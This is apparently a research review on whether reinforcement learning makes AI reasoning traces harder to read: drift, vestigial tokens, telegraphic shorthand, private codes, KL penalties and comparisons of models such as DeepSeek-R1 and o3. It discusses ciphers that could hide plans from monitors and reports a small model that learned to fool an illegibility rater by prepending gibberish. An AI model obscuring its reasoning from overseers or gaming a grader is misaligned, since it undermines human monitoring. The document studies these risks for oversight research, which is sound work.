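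*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought* describes experiments that deliberately produced similar text in small models. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from R1's traces, raised the sampling temperature to make unlikely tokens more common, and added a bonus for unpredictable output. Over several runs, accuracy on school maths problems held steady or rose while nonsense tokens piled up. The useful reasoning between them stayed readable, and the model seemed to ignore the nonsense. Runs with a lower temperature or without the bonus produced little or no nonsense.

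The same few tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in runs with different random seeds. This suggests that something in the starting model made them more likely, since chance alone would have produced different tokens in each run.

More attempts at the same tasks should average out accidental associations, so vestigial text should level off in a run on a fixed set of problems. New tasks create new accidental associations, so the amount of vestigial text could keep growing if developers spend larger budgets mostly on new tasks. Deleting this text should make little difference to accuracy, unless the model uses it in one of the indirect ways described above.

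### Shorter wording when length costs something

Some training runs do penalize long answers. When Meta trained CWM, a correct coding or maths answer initially earned the full reward of 1 if it was no longer than 8,000 tokens. Above that, the reward fell linearly, reaching −1 at 64,000 tokens. Over the first 10,000 training steps, Meta raised the 8,000-token threshold until it reached the hard limit and the penalty disappeared.

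At the initial setting, a correct answer of 22,000 tokens earned 0.5, and removing one token added 0.00004 to the reward. By the toy formula, a rare habit with a benefit this small would need nearly 800 billion attempts to be distinguishable from noise. A general habit of leaving out small words might save 5% of the tokens, or 1,100. That would add 0.04 to the reward and be distinguishable after about 650,000 attempts. Training should therefore select a general telegraphic style much more easily than any single abbreviation.

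A length limit has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward.

The shorthand that results may not be very efficient. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an essay on the traces of DeepSeek V3.2, looks at puzzles about the order of events named after animals. DeepSeek had penalised long traces, and the model's writing became terser as each trace went on, dropping verbs and spaces. The model also abbreviated the animals' names, but "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One shorthand passage of 92 tokens would have taken 89 written out in full.

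According to the essay, the model was imitating the quick notes people make, which are common in its pretraining data. Some of the Chinese words it occasionally used even contained the kind of error people make when they type Chinese phonetically and pick the wrong character with the same sound. Such notes can still be hard to read, since, as one commenter on the essay observes, nobody else may be able to follow a person's private shorthand.

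Attempts to make models compress their reasoning have mostly made them reason less. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a target of 50 tokens per response. It learned to hit the target exactly and mostly stopped doing useful calculation. When the researchers lowered the target gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text generally remained legible. The paper acknowledges that larger models might be able to compress their reasoning without losing as much accuracy.

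Padding a trace to reach a target length may also damage its language. A commenter on the same report rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for forecasts and penalised it for straying from a set length. The traces looked normal with a target of 600 tokens, became strange at 1,000, and were gibberish at about 1,600. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote.

If length drives the change, traces should get denser as training continues, until shortening them further loses more reward through wrong answers than it gains. After that, density should stay about the same unless the length penalty changes. A larger model may be able to compress further before it starts making mistakes, so density could level off at different points for different base models.

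### Wording that helps the model but not the reader

In this case, odd wording raises the success rate even though the reward doesn't penalize length. A model might stretch a word to cover an idea that English has no short name for, then rely on the new meaning later in the trace. 1a3orn gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which writes "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning. That use is easy to follow, but a long series of similar shifts could make a trace unreadable to people while the model can still use it.

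Sullivan and Koller cite earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning taught small networks to communicate with each other. In one, networks that started from scratch invented simple codes. In another, language models shifted the meanings of words. So rewarding success can create or change a language. But those networks started with much less ordinary language than a modern base model.

A private meaning is also harder to establish than in the toy case with "lantern", because the model has to learn both to write the word in its new sense and to read it in that sense. If it learns only to write it, the new usage will probably cause mistakes, and d will be negative. 1a3orn adds that English already offers many fine distinctions, for example between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one. A model would have little reason to build a code on top of them.

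Odd text already in the traces could offer a way around this obstacle. A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought* expects models to learn to make some use of gibberish simply because it is there. 1a3orn describes a similar path, in which meaningless tokens survive by accident and later become useful to the model. Drift and vestigial text would then matter even if they were harmless at first, because selection could act on them.

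This kind of drift should respond most strongly to scale. Larger runs can detect smaller advantages, and the push from each advantage grows in proportion to the number of attempts. 1a3orn predicts that removing such text would greatly hurt performance. Requiring the model to write plainly would also reduce its accuracy, and the loss should grow as the model relies more on its own way of using words.

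A trace's language can drift without the model trying to hide its reasoning. 1a3orn considers deliberate concealment unlikely if developers don't train on the content of the trace. He notes that when o3 works on science questions, it uses the word "marinade" about 8,300 times as often as the word appears in ordinary text, compared with about 6,900 times as often on alignment tests. A model that used the word to hide things from overseers would presumably use it more often on the alignment tests.

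### Does missing pressure add up to erosion?

Outcome reward doesn't constrain the wording of a trace, but that alone doesn't mean the wording will keep moving away from ordinary language. For readability to keep falling as RL compute grows, either random changes must accumulate faster than anything reverses them, or unusual wording must give the model an advantage.

Sullivan and Koller's main theorem shows that outcome reward places no upper limit on drift, which they measure as the distance (KL divergence) between the model's output and a theoretical distribution of human language. The proof constructs models that give more and more weight to the least human-like trace for each question, always followed by the right answer, so reward never falls. Such models can exist, but the proof does not imply that training would find them. Supervised fine-tuning does have an upper limit on drift, because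 it pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts. Sullivan and Koller write that reinforcement learning does not in itself cause drift.

They also prove that however much drift a developer allows, a model that drifts further can always earn a higher reward, and they conclude that limiting drift must limit performance. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the traces, and it assumes that people sometimes give wrong answers. A model that wrote perfect English and always answered correctly would therefore count as infinitely far from human language.

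Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model writes human-like traces but gets the right answers on problems people usually get wrong, the meaning of its traces must have changed. But the model could instead write the clear, correct solution that few people find. Their measure would count that as drift, though a reader would have no trouble following it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the best-performing models must be hard to read, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it in an experiment.

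Their experiments give better evidence that something pushes wording away from ordinary language. The three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on school maths problems. The small reader models were worse at guessing Llama's and Gemma's answers when Llama and Gemma had trained by reinforcement learning than when they had learned to imitate written solutions. For Qwen, the training method made almost no difference.

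Qwen had less to learn than Llama and Gemma. Before training, it already gave the right answer 61% of the time, counting both its first and its last answer, but it often carried on and invented further questions. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 79%, largely by teaching it to stop after answering. Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, and that there is little or none when training brings out what the model can already do.

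If that is right, readability depends less on total RL compute than on how much of it goes to tasks beyond the base model's abilities. Developers who want better models have good reason to choose such tasks.

This evidence is weak, though, because only one of the three models, Qwen, was already good at the task, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to novelty. The comparison also uses models that had copied written solutions, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the traces less readable than the base models' own.

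New training methods may change the balance between noise and advantage. *DRACO* (2026) replaces the single advantage for an attempt with a separate one for each step, and *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) varies the credit from token to token. Neither change adds a preference for ordinary language. If these methods assign credit more accurately, useless text will gain less from the successes around it, which should reduce random drift and vestigial text. But less noise also makes small advantages easier to detect. In the toy case, halving the noise cuts the number of attempts needed to a quarter. A developer could then see less gibberish and faster selection of any odd wording that helps.

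## Why pretraining and sampling keep traces close to ordinary language

Outcome reward leaves a model free to change its wording, but reinforcement learning doesn't start from a blank network, and no run tries out every possible way of writing. The case for expecting traces to stay readable, the anchoring argument, has three parts:

1. Training starts from a base model that already reasons in ordinary text.
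2. Training can reinforce only the text that the model samples, and the model rarely samples text that pretraining made unlikely.
3. Some developers add a KL penalty, which takes away reward when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

### Base models already reason in ordinary text

A base model can often solve a problem in plain English without any reinforcement learning if its response starts the right way. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of a response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version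 of Olmo trained by reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%.

The team then gave both base models 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The probability of the useful opening rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. In a token-by-token comparison, each trained model differed from its base model most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that, so training had mainly made a common English opening more likely.

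Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the gain from training depends on words that the base model would not have chosen. They had Qwen3-4B and a version trained by reinforcement learning both predict every next token on 120 AIME problems. The response used the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where their top choices differed, and the base model's token everywhere else. This raised accuracy from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Starting the base model's response with "Alright" alone produced 35% of the trained model's gain.

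The most visible changes in the trained model's writing were also in plain English. It used "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. A few such words can redirect a whole response, because the base model continues from whatever comes before. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

These results fit the anchoring argument well, but they come from small models and from maths problems that the base models could already sometimes solve.

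### The chance of sampling a private code

Training cannot reinforce a phrase that never appears in an attempt. A phrase with probability p at each opportunity appears on average N × p times in N draws, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a private code consists of three tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.001. The code then has a probability of one in a billion, so it appears on average once in a billion draws, and there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear in them at all.

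If the code could start anywhere in a 10,000-token trace, 100,000 attempts would contain a billion draws. But most codes would be useful only at particular points, and the model learns almost nothing from a single appearance. By the formula from the "lantern" case, with one opportunity per attempt, a phrase this rare would need about 2.5 trillion attempts to stand out from the noise if it raised the success rate by one percentage point, and still a billion if it raised the rate by 50 points.

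These figures depend heavily on the sampling temperature, which divides the log-odds between competing tokens when the model picks the next one. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The table shows this effect for the case with two competing words.

| Sampling temperature | Chance of sampling a word that has probability 0.001 at temperature 1 | Draws for three such words in a row to appear once |
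|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 10 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 1 billion |
| 1.3 | 0.5% | 8.5 million |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1 million |

However, drift can happen one token at a time. Suppose each of three odd tokens raises the success rate by one percentage point on its own. The first appears once in 1,000 draws. Once training has made it common, the second follows it once in 1,000 draws, and once the second is common, the third follows at the same rate. Each step needs about 2.5 million attempts, so all three need about 7.5 million, which is well within reach of a large run.

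The sampling barrier therefore protects only against codes that have no benefit until the model adopts them in full. Shorthand can spread gradually under a length limit, because dropping one "the" saves a token whether or not the model drops the next. A cipher for hiding a plan can't spread this way, because a monitor can still read a plan with one enciphered word.

The barrier is also lower for styles that the base model has seen in pretraining. The calculation multiplies the three probabilities as if the tokens were independent, but a model that has written two words of shorthand is much more likely to write a third. If the second and third tokens each have a probability of 0.3 after the first, the three appear together about once in 11,000 draws. Sampling therefore does little to prevent telegraphic notes, which people write all the time, though it makes an invented cipher very unlikely.

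Research on which problems a model can solve points to a similar limit. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models could solve at least once in a fixed number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning. Across the benchmarks tested, the models lost more questions from this set than they gained. That result concerns solutions, and the paper's evidence on wording is less reassuring. Some of the trained models became less certain about each token on average, which gives unusual words more chances to appear, even as their final answers became more uniform.

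### The KL penalty

Developers can also hold a model near its starting point directly. With a KL penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

where r is the reward for response y to question x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model (often the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning) and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model would write a token one time in 1,000 and the model in training now always writes it, the token costs about 6.9β. At β = 0.001 that is 0.007, so the token pays for itself if it raises the success rate by 0.7 percentage points. A hundred such tokens in one trace would cost 0.69, which is most of the reward for a correct answer. Many developers leave the penalty out, though. In *DAPO* (2025), the report on an open training method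 of that name, researchers dropped it because a model that learns to write long traces can move far from its starting point anyway. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers kept the penalty for stability but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. A penalty of that kind slows drift without stopping it, because the reference model drifts too.

### How far training has moved models so far

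*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, gives the most detailed measurement of this distance. The team studied two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, with different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. Each trained model wrote solutions to AIME problems, and at every token the team compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's, given the same preceding text. They then had the base model write solutions and swapped in the trained model's tokens where the probabilities differed most, to see how many swaps it took to match the trained model's accuracy.

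| Recipe | Positions with almost no change | AIME 2024 accuracy, base and trained | Swapped tokens needed to match the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | over 98% | 8%, 26% | 38 per response (3.9%) |
| DAPO | over 83% | 8%, 45% | 280 per response (7.8%) |

DAPO left most token positions unchanged even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on example text changed far more positions, throughout the response.

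Where the trained and base models did differ, the trained model mostly chose words that the base model already ranked highly. Over 80% of the DAPO model's top choices at these positions were among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a base probability below 0.01. At most 17% of positions changed noticeably, so fewer than one position in a hundred had a word that the base model would rarely have written. The DAPO figures imply a response length of roughly 3,600 tokens, so that is at most about 30 tokens per response.

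Another way to measure the distance is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ_t log π_base(w_t | x, w_<t) )

Here L is the number of tokens, and a lower value means that the base model is more likely to have written the text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model's responses had values in the lower part of the base model's range, so they were text that the base model already tended to write. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that responses became more likely under the base model as training went on.

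How close traces stay to ordinary language depends on how the developer samples. *SAGE* (2026) describes training methods that guide a model towards solutions it would rarely try. On two AIME geometry problems, these methods produced more responses that were very unlikely under the base model than standard training did. A developer could therefore weaken the base model's influence on traces by encouraging exploration, without using more compute.

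Both kinds of measurement can miss a loss of readability. Perplexity averages over the whole response, so 30 tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would raise it by only about 6% in a response of 3,600 tokens. Comparing probabilities at each position can miss drift because a base model given a page of strange text will predict more strange text. Its probabilities could closely match those of a trained model that had drifted a long way, if both were given the same page. Neither measurement can detect an ordinary word that has changed its meaning, as when Sullivan and Koller's small model mixed up a dog with its grooming.

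Meng and colleagues also did the reverse, replacing some of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices. With the SimpleRL model, about 29 replacements per response brought AIME accuracy back down to the base model's level. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader, and many meant much the same as the words they replaced. So wordings that look equivalent can have different success rates, and training can select between them. In the cases Meng and colleagues studied, the more successful word was usually an ordinary one.

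### Rewarding a small model for unreadable maths

If odd wording were easy to reach, a model rewarded for it should find it quickly. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to produce such wording. The researcher trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 7,500 maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for traces that didn't look like readable mathematics. The prompt told the model that its reasoning could be weird and that nobody would see it.

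Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each trace for illegibility from 0 (ordinary maths) to 1 (random characters). Plain English reasoning scored 0.33, and the same kind of text with most of its vowels removed scored 0.41. A sentence about pleasant weather also scored 0.41 because it contained no maths. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps, or 4 million attempts and a billion tokens.

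In the table, i is the illegibility rating, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the response has the right format.

| Run | Rater | Reward | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak | (0.5 + i × (1 + c)) × f | A long stretch of gibberish, then an ordinary solution |
| B | stronger | same as A | Much the same string of small words for every problem |
| C | weak | same as A, but 0 unless i is above 0.5 | Word salad that didn't help with the problem |
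| D | weak | (0.5 + i) × c | Ordinary maths, with the last line repeated many times |

In run A, the model learned to fool the rater by putting gibberish in front of readable solutions. The rater was prompted to ignore redundant text and distractors, but it still gave these solutions high illegibility ratings. The stronger rater first picked out the lines that looked most like maths and rated only those. The model never found a way to fool it, even after training ten times as long as it had needed to fool the weak one.

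The reward formulas help explain where the other runs stopped. Under the formula for A and B, a perfectly clear, correct solution earned 0.5, while complete gibberish with a wrong answer earned 1.5. Gibberish with a correct answer would have earned 2.5, but the model first had to find gibberish that helped. Under D's formula, a wrong answer earned nothing, so giving up readable reasoning lowered the reward from the start. No run produced a trace that was both unreadable and useful. Accuracy in the unreadable runs rose slowly, but the researcher attributes most of this to better guessing without reasoning, and it stayed far below the accuracy of short runs with readable traces.

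These results support the idea that private codes are hard to discover. At temperature 1, a code of three tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would have appeared about once among the billion tokens in the run. If such a code can't emerge when the reward favours unreadable text, it is less likely to emerge from outcome reward alone. But the set-up may have caused the failure. The rater scored vowel-less English barely higher than plain English and the same as text about the weather, so a model that moved gradually towards a useful shorthand gained little. The researcher didn't search widely for better training settings against the stronger rater and advises readers to treat the result very cautiously. A commenter on the experiment predicted that a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop reasoning that is unreadable and still useful.

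### Distilled models at high temperature

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes the broader set of experiments that produced the nonsense tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". The researchers started from two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. Each training step typically used 128 maths questions with 5 attempts at each. They varied the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 1.5 and the KL coefficient β from −0.1 to 0.1, and tested several length targets. A Grok model rated the readability of some of the traces from 0 to 100.

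Temperature mattered most. On school maths problems, odd tokens spread at a temperature of 1.5 with a bonus for unpredictable output, but were rare or absent at 1.3. Similarly, the calculated number of draws needed to get three unlikely words in a row falls from a billion at temperature 1 to a million at 1.5.

A longer run on about 64,000 varied problems, with a temperature of 1.5 and no bonus, had a more lasting effect. The trained model still wrote occasional nonsense when sampled at a temperature of 1. In a problem about walnut trees, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number", with "FFFFFF" in place of the usual "I". The nonsense mostly replaced filler words, and the calculations were easy to follow. The model had learned to produce what began as sampling noise, which is the risk of relying on sampling to keep a model's language ordinary.

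The runs with a negative β reversed the usual penalty and rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model. Many of these models wrote a correct, readable solution and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation, the easiest way to earn the reward without spoiling the answer. With a temperature of 0.3 and β = −0.05, the traces often stayed fully readable even after two passes through the training problems, because at this temperature the model almost never sampled anything odd enough to reinforce.

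The length targets didn't produce a code either. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model was given a target of 10 tokens on some problems and 500 on others. After 8,000 examples, it used about 270 tokens when the target was 10, with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. To reach 500 tokens, it sometimes made up a second problem.

In all these settings, the part of the trace used to solve the problem stayed readable. But most of the problems needed only a few lines of arithmetic, which plain English expresses well. The school maths runs were also short. One had 234 steps, or about 150,000 attempts at the usual settings, whereas in the toy calculation it takes millions of attempts to select a small advantage in wording. The training also changed only a small set of added weights, to save compute.

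### Longer runs and harder tasks

Some evidence suggests that the anchor weakens as training does more. Meng and colleagues' DAPO model gained about twice as much accuracy as their SimpleRL model, and the base model needed about seven times as many swapped tokens to match it. The recipes and training data differed, so this isn't a clean test of scale. But in a separate DAPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the distance between saved copies and the base model grew throughout training. The 1% of positions that changed most moved away faster than the rest. The run had only 200 steps, so nobody knows whether this growth levels off.

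Yue and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the model was about as accurate on a single attempt as it was without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems when it had 128 attempts at each. This comparison doesn't measure readability, but it suggests that a mild penalty need not reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

Sullivan and Koller discuss a hypothesis called RL's Razor, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a solution close to the base model. They think this keeps drift small when a good solution exists nearby, as with Qwen, but not when the task is new to the model, as with Llama and Gemma.

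Harder tasks may not always make traces less readable. Llama's traces lost more readability than Gemma's, although Gemma did worse on the task. Sullivan and Koller suggest that when nearly every attempt fails, the weights hardly change, so the model stays near its starting point. If they are right, drift should be greatest on tasks that the base model usually fails but occasionally solves. The experiments on distilled models used far easier problems, so they may have tested the conditions least likely to cause drift.

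Pretraining can also pull a model's reasoning toward a language other than the one its reader needs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in languages with little training text, warns that reinforcement learning can make reasoning revert to the model's dominant language. In one case it cites, a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped using the requested language entirely. Adding a separate reward for staying in that language fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

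### Model-written traces in the training data

The anchoring argument depends on the base model having learned to reason from human writing, which is less and less true. Wang and colleagues examined the data for Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, and found that 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". This helps explain why the word is such an effective cue.

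To show that the data had caused the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of mid-training data and retrained the model. They then made each version start its response with "Chicken". Accuracy on MATH-500 was 2.4% for the version trained on the original data and 37.2% for the version trained on the edited data, which scored 38.3% when it started with "Okay". On one algebra problem, the original version invented a question about chicken nuggets, while the edited version solved the problem it had been given. The edited version still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts.

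The same method worked on instructions. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy from 6% to 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step".

An ordinary word can therefore pick up a second, private function from training data, without any reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the change was harmless and easy to spot. But the same process would apply if a developer trained a new base model on traces from an older model whose language had drifted. The older model's odd phrases would then be likely in the new model's output from the start. If the data raised the probability of each token in a three-token code from 0.001 to 0.1, the code would appear about once in 1,000 draws instead of once in a billion. A KL penalty would also discourage the new model from dropping the odd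 phrases, because its reference model would have learned them too.

Filtering late-stage training data may not be enough to undo such habits. After Wang and colleagues removed "Okay" from the mid-training data, the model almost stopped using the word unprompted, with its probability falling from 15% to about one in two million. But the model still reasoned well when the researchers wrote "Okay" for it, probably because it had learned to associate the word with reasoning earlier in pretraining.

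## What has been measured as reinforcement learning increased

Readability should fall as RL compute grows if outcome reward steadily pushes traces away from ordinary language, and stay roughly flat if pretraining keeps them close to it. A developer could test this by scoring readability at several levels of RL compute, using the same base model and tasks. No frontier developer appears to have published such a test. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models with one another. A few studies follow a single training run, but they mostly track monitorability rather than readability.

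### DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixes English and Chinese

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a rare public example of a large model trained on outcome reward and little else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of its V3 model, skipping supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

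DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's traces had "poor readability" and sometimes combined English and Chinese in one response. It attributes the mixing to the pretraining data, which covered several languages, especially those two. The case shows that readability can suffer in a run of this size, but not how quickly, because DeepSeek gives no readability score for R1-Zero and doesn't say how often it mixed languages.

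The run included a KL penalty (β = 0.001), but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest copy every 400 steps, about 25 times in all, so the penalty could only slow the drift. By the formula from the "lantern" case, 5.3 million attempts are enough to select a one-in-a-thousand word that raises the success rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

DeepSeek counted ten ordinary words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning different kinds of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 it doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of the change in vocabulary may therefore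 come from the new limit rather than from additional training.

Mixing languages is also a mild loss of readability, since a bilingual reader can still follow the trace. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 500 competition maths problems. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, switching about seven times per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. It switched slightly more often per token in longer traces. Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, so it could increase mixing even if the model's rate of switching at any given length stayed the same.

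It is unclear whether switching languages helps the model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* suggests it may, partly because the model sometimes changes language when it runs into difficulty. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy. If that is right, mixing is closer to undirected drift between equally good wordings than to a private code that helps the model, and developers should be able to remove it without losing much accuracy.

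### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 changed in a different way. Its traces are in English, but they repeat certain words in odd places. Besides "marinade" and "watchers", it overuses "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions", and "illusions" also appears in the GPT-5 lines that METR uncovered. When Emmons and colleagues damaged good traces to test their judge, they modelled the damage on problematic traces of this kind that Schoen and colleagues had identified in 2025.

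o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, so it is tempting to blame the extra reinforcement learning. But 1a3orn's word counts compare o3 with ordinary text and not with o1. Without counts from o1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the vocabulary grew with compute, appeared early and stayed, or came from some change in the training data. OpenAI doesn't publish o3's raw traces either, so the public examples come from a small number of safety tests that may not be typical.

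### Fourteen models on the same questions

Jose's 2025 study of illegible reasoning is still the broadest comparison of readability itself, though the hosting problem affected it. He gave 14 reasoning models graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and had a language model rate how illegible each trace was. Many models wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave perfectly readable final answers.

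Anthropic's Claude was the exception. Its traces stayed legible, though the comparison doesn't show why. Claude's writing can still be hard to read. Sullivan and Koller note that people have built "Claudish-to-English translators" for the style of Anthropic's models. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." That is mild compared with what Jose found in other models, but a trace can avoid gibberish and still be tiring to read.

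Jose also found that DeepSeek-V3 wrote readable text. Because R1 started from the base version of V3, something DeepSeek did afterwards must have caused the difference. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but DeepSeek also gave R1 two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which should have made its traces easier to read.

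R1's score is also uncertain because of the hosting problem and because Emmons and colleagues, whose tests included GPQA-Diamond, gave R1 an average legibility of 99.2%. Their scale runs from 0 to 4, and a trace with any flaw loses at least one point, so the judge can have noticed flaws in at most about 3% of the R1 traces they scored.

The two studies used different judges and instructions. Emmons and colleagues also scored only traces that led to a correct answer, which would explain the gap if illegible traces usually failed. Jose tested this by sampling repeated answers to the same questions and comparing each trace's legibility with whether its answer was correct. The correlation was 0.061, so legibility explained about 0.4% of the variation in success. Excluding traces with wrong answers should therefore make little difference within a question. It could still matter across questions,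 because harder questions produce less legible traces and fewer correct answers. I suspect the results conflict because of both judging and hosting, but neither study tested that.

Jose also tested whether models use the illegible text. He forced them to answer from only the legible portions of their traces, and accuracy fell by 53%. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the text means something to the model even when people can't read it. The near-zero correlation makes that harder to accept, because a useful private language should appear more often in successful attempts. Accuracy may also have fallen because cutting out a passage removes any ordinary steps mixed in with it and leaves a broken trace unlike those the model saw in training. The vestigial explanation, in which odd tokens only help to trigger reasoning, would also fit both results.

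Sullivan and Koller's own models depended on their traces. When the researchers swapped a model's trace for a different one, the probability of its original answer fell by roughly 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. Only Llama's and Gemma's traces became harder for other models to follow after reinforcement learning, so a trace can become less readable while the model still depends on it.

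### Why these comparisons give no curve

No available pair of models differs only in RL compute.

| Pair | Difference in reinforcement learning | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | R1 had far more | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and a reward for keeping to one language |
| R1-Zero and R1 | R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, R1 about 41,000 | The same fine-tuning and language reward, for R1 only |
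| o1 and o3 | o3 had perhaps ten times more | Unknown changes in data and methods, and OpenAI keeps the traces private |
| R1 and its 32-billion-parameter distilled version | The distilled version had none of its own | A much smaller base model, which learned by imitating R1 |

R1-Zero used about two and a half times as much compute as R1 and was harder to read, which fits the erosion argument but is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek designed R1's training specifically to fix R1-Zero's readability, so the difference would probably exist even if both models had used the same compute.

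The last pair shows how much the base model matters. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, R1 and its distilled version were almost equally accurate, at 70% and 68%. But R1 ranked third of 12 on how much its traces helped small models, while the distilled version ranked tenth, even though it had learned from R1's traces.

Accuracy isn't a good proxy for compute either. More accurate models still tended to write less helpful traces when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, but Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was more accurate than the larger Qwen3-8B on these tests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which ranked 11th and 9th, fit the pattern, but because they differ in size, comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of reinforcement learning.

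A released model's traces may also not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because developers can train the model on clean traces afterward, as they did with Qwen3.

The comparisons hint that reasoning traces are more likely to lose steps than to use strange words. Emmons and colleagues found that all five of their models scored lower on coverage than on legibility. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 99.7% for legibility but 96.7% for coverage, and the judge flagged cases in which its final solution was "never mentioned or supported by the reasoning". This fits the model's poor rank for helping small models. Neither fault was common in these models.

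### Language consistency over one training run

DeepSeek provides a rare measurement of wording at successive points in one run. Its researchers took a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same examples that R1 started from, and continued with reinforcement learning in two versions. One version rewarded only results. The other added a language consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

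Consistency stayed stable with this reward but gradually worsened without it as the number of training steps grew. The version with the reward did about as well in maths as the version without it, and slightly worse in coding.

This design addresses the forecasting question much more directly than any comparison between finished models, because the base model and training problems stayed the same and the decline tracked the number of training steps. The result also contradicts a simple version of the anchoring argument, since the model kept moving away from single-language text after it had learned to write it.

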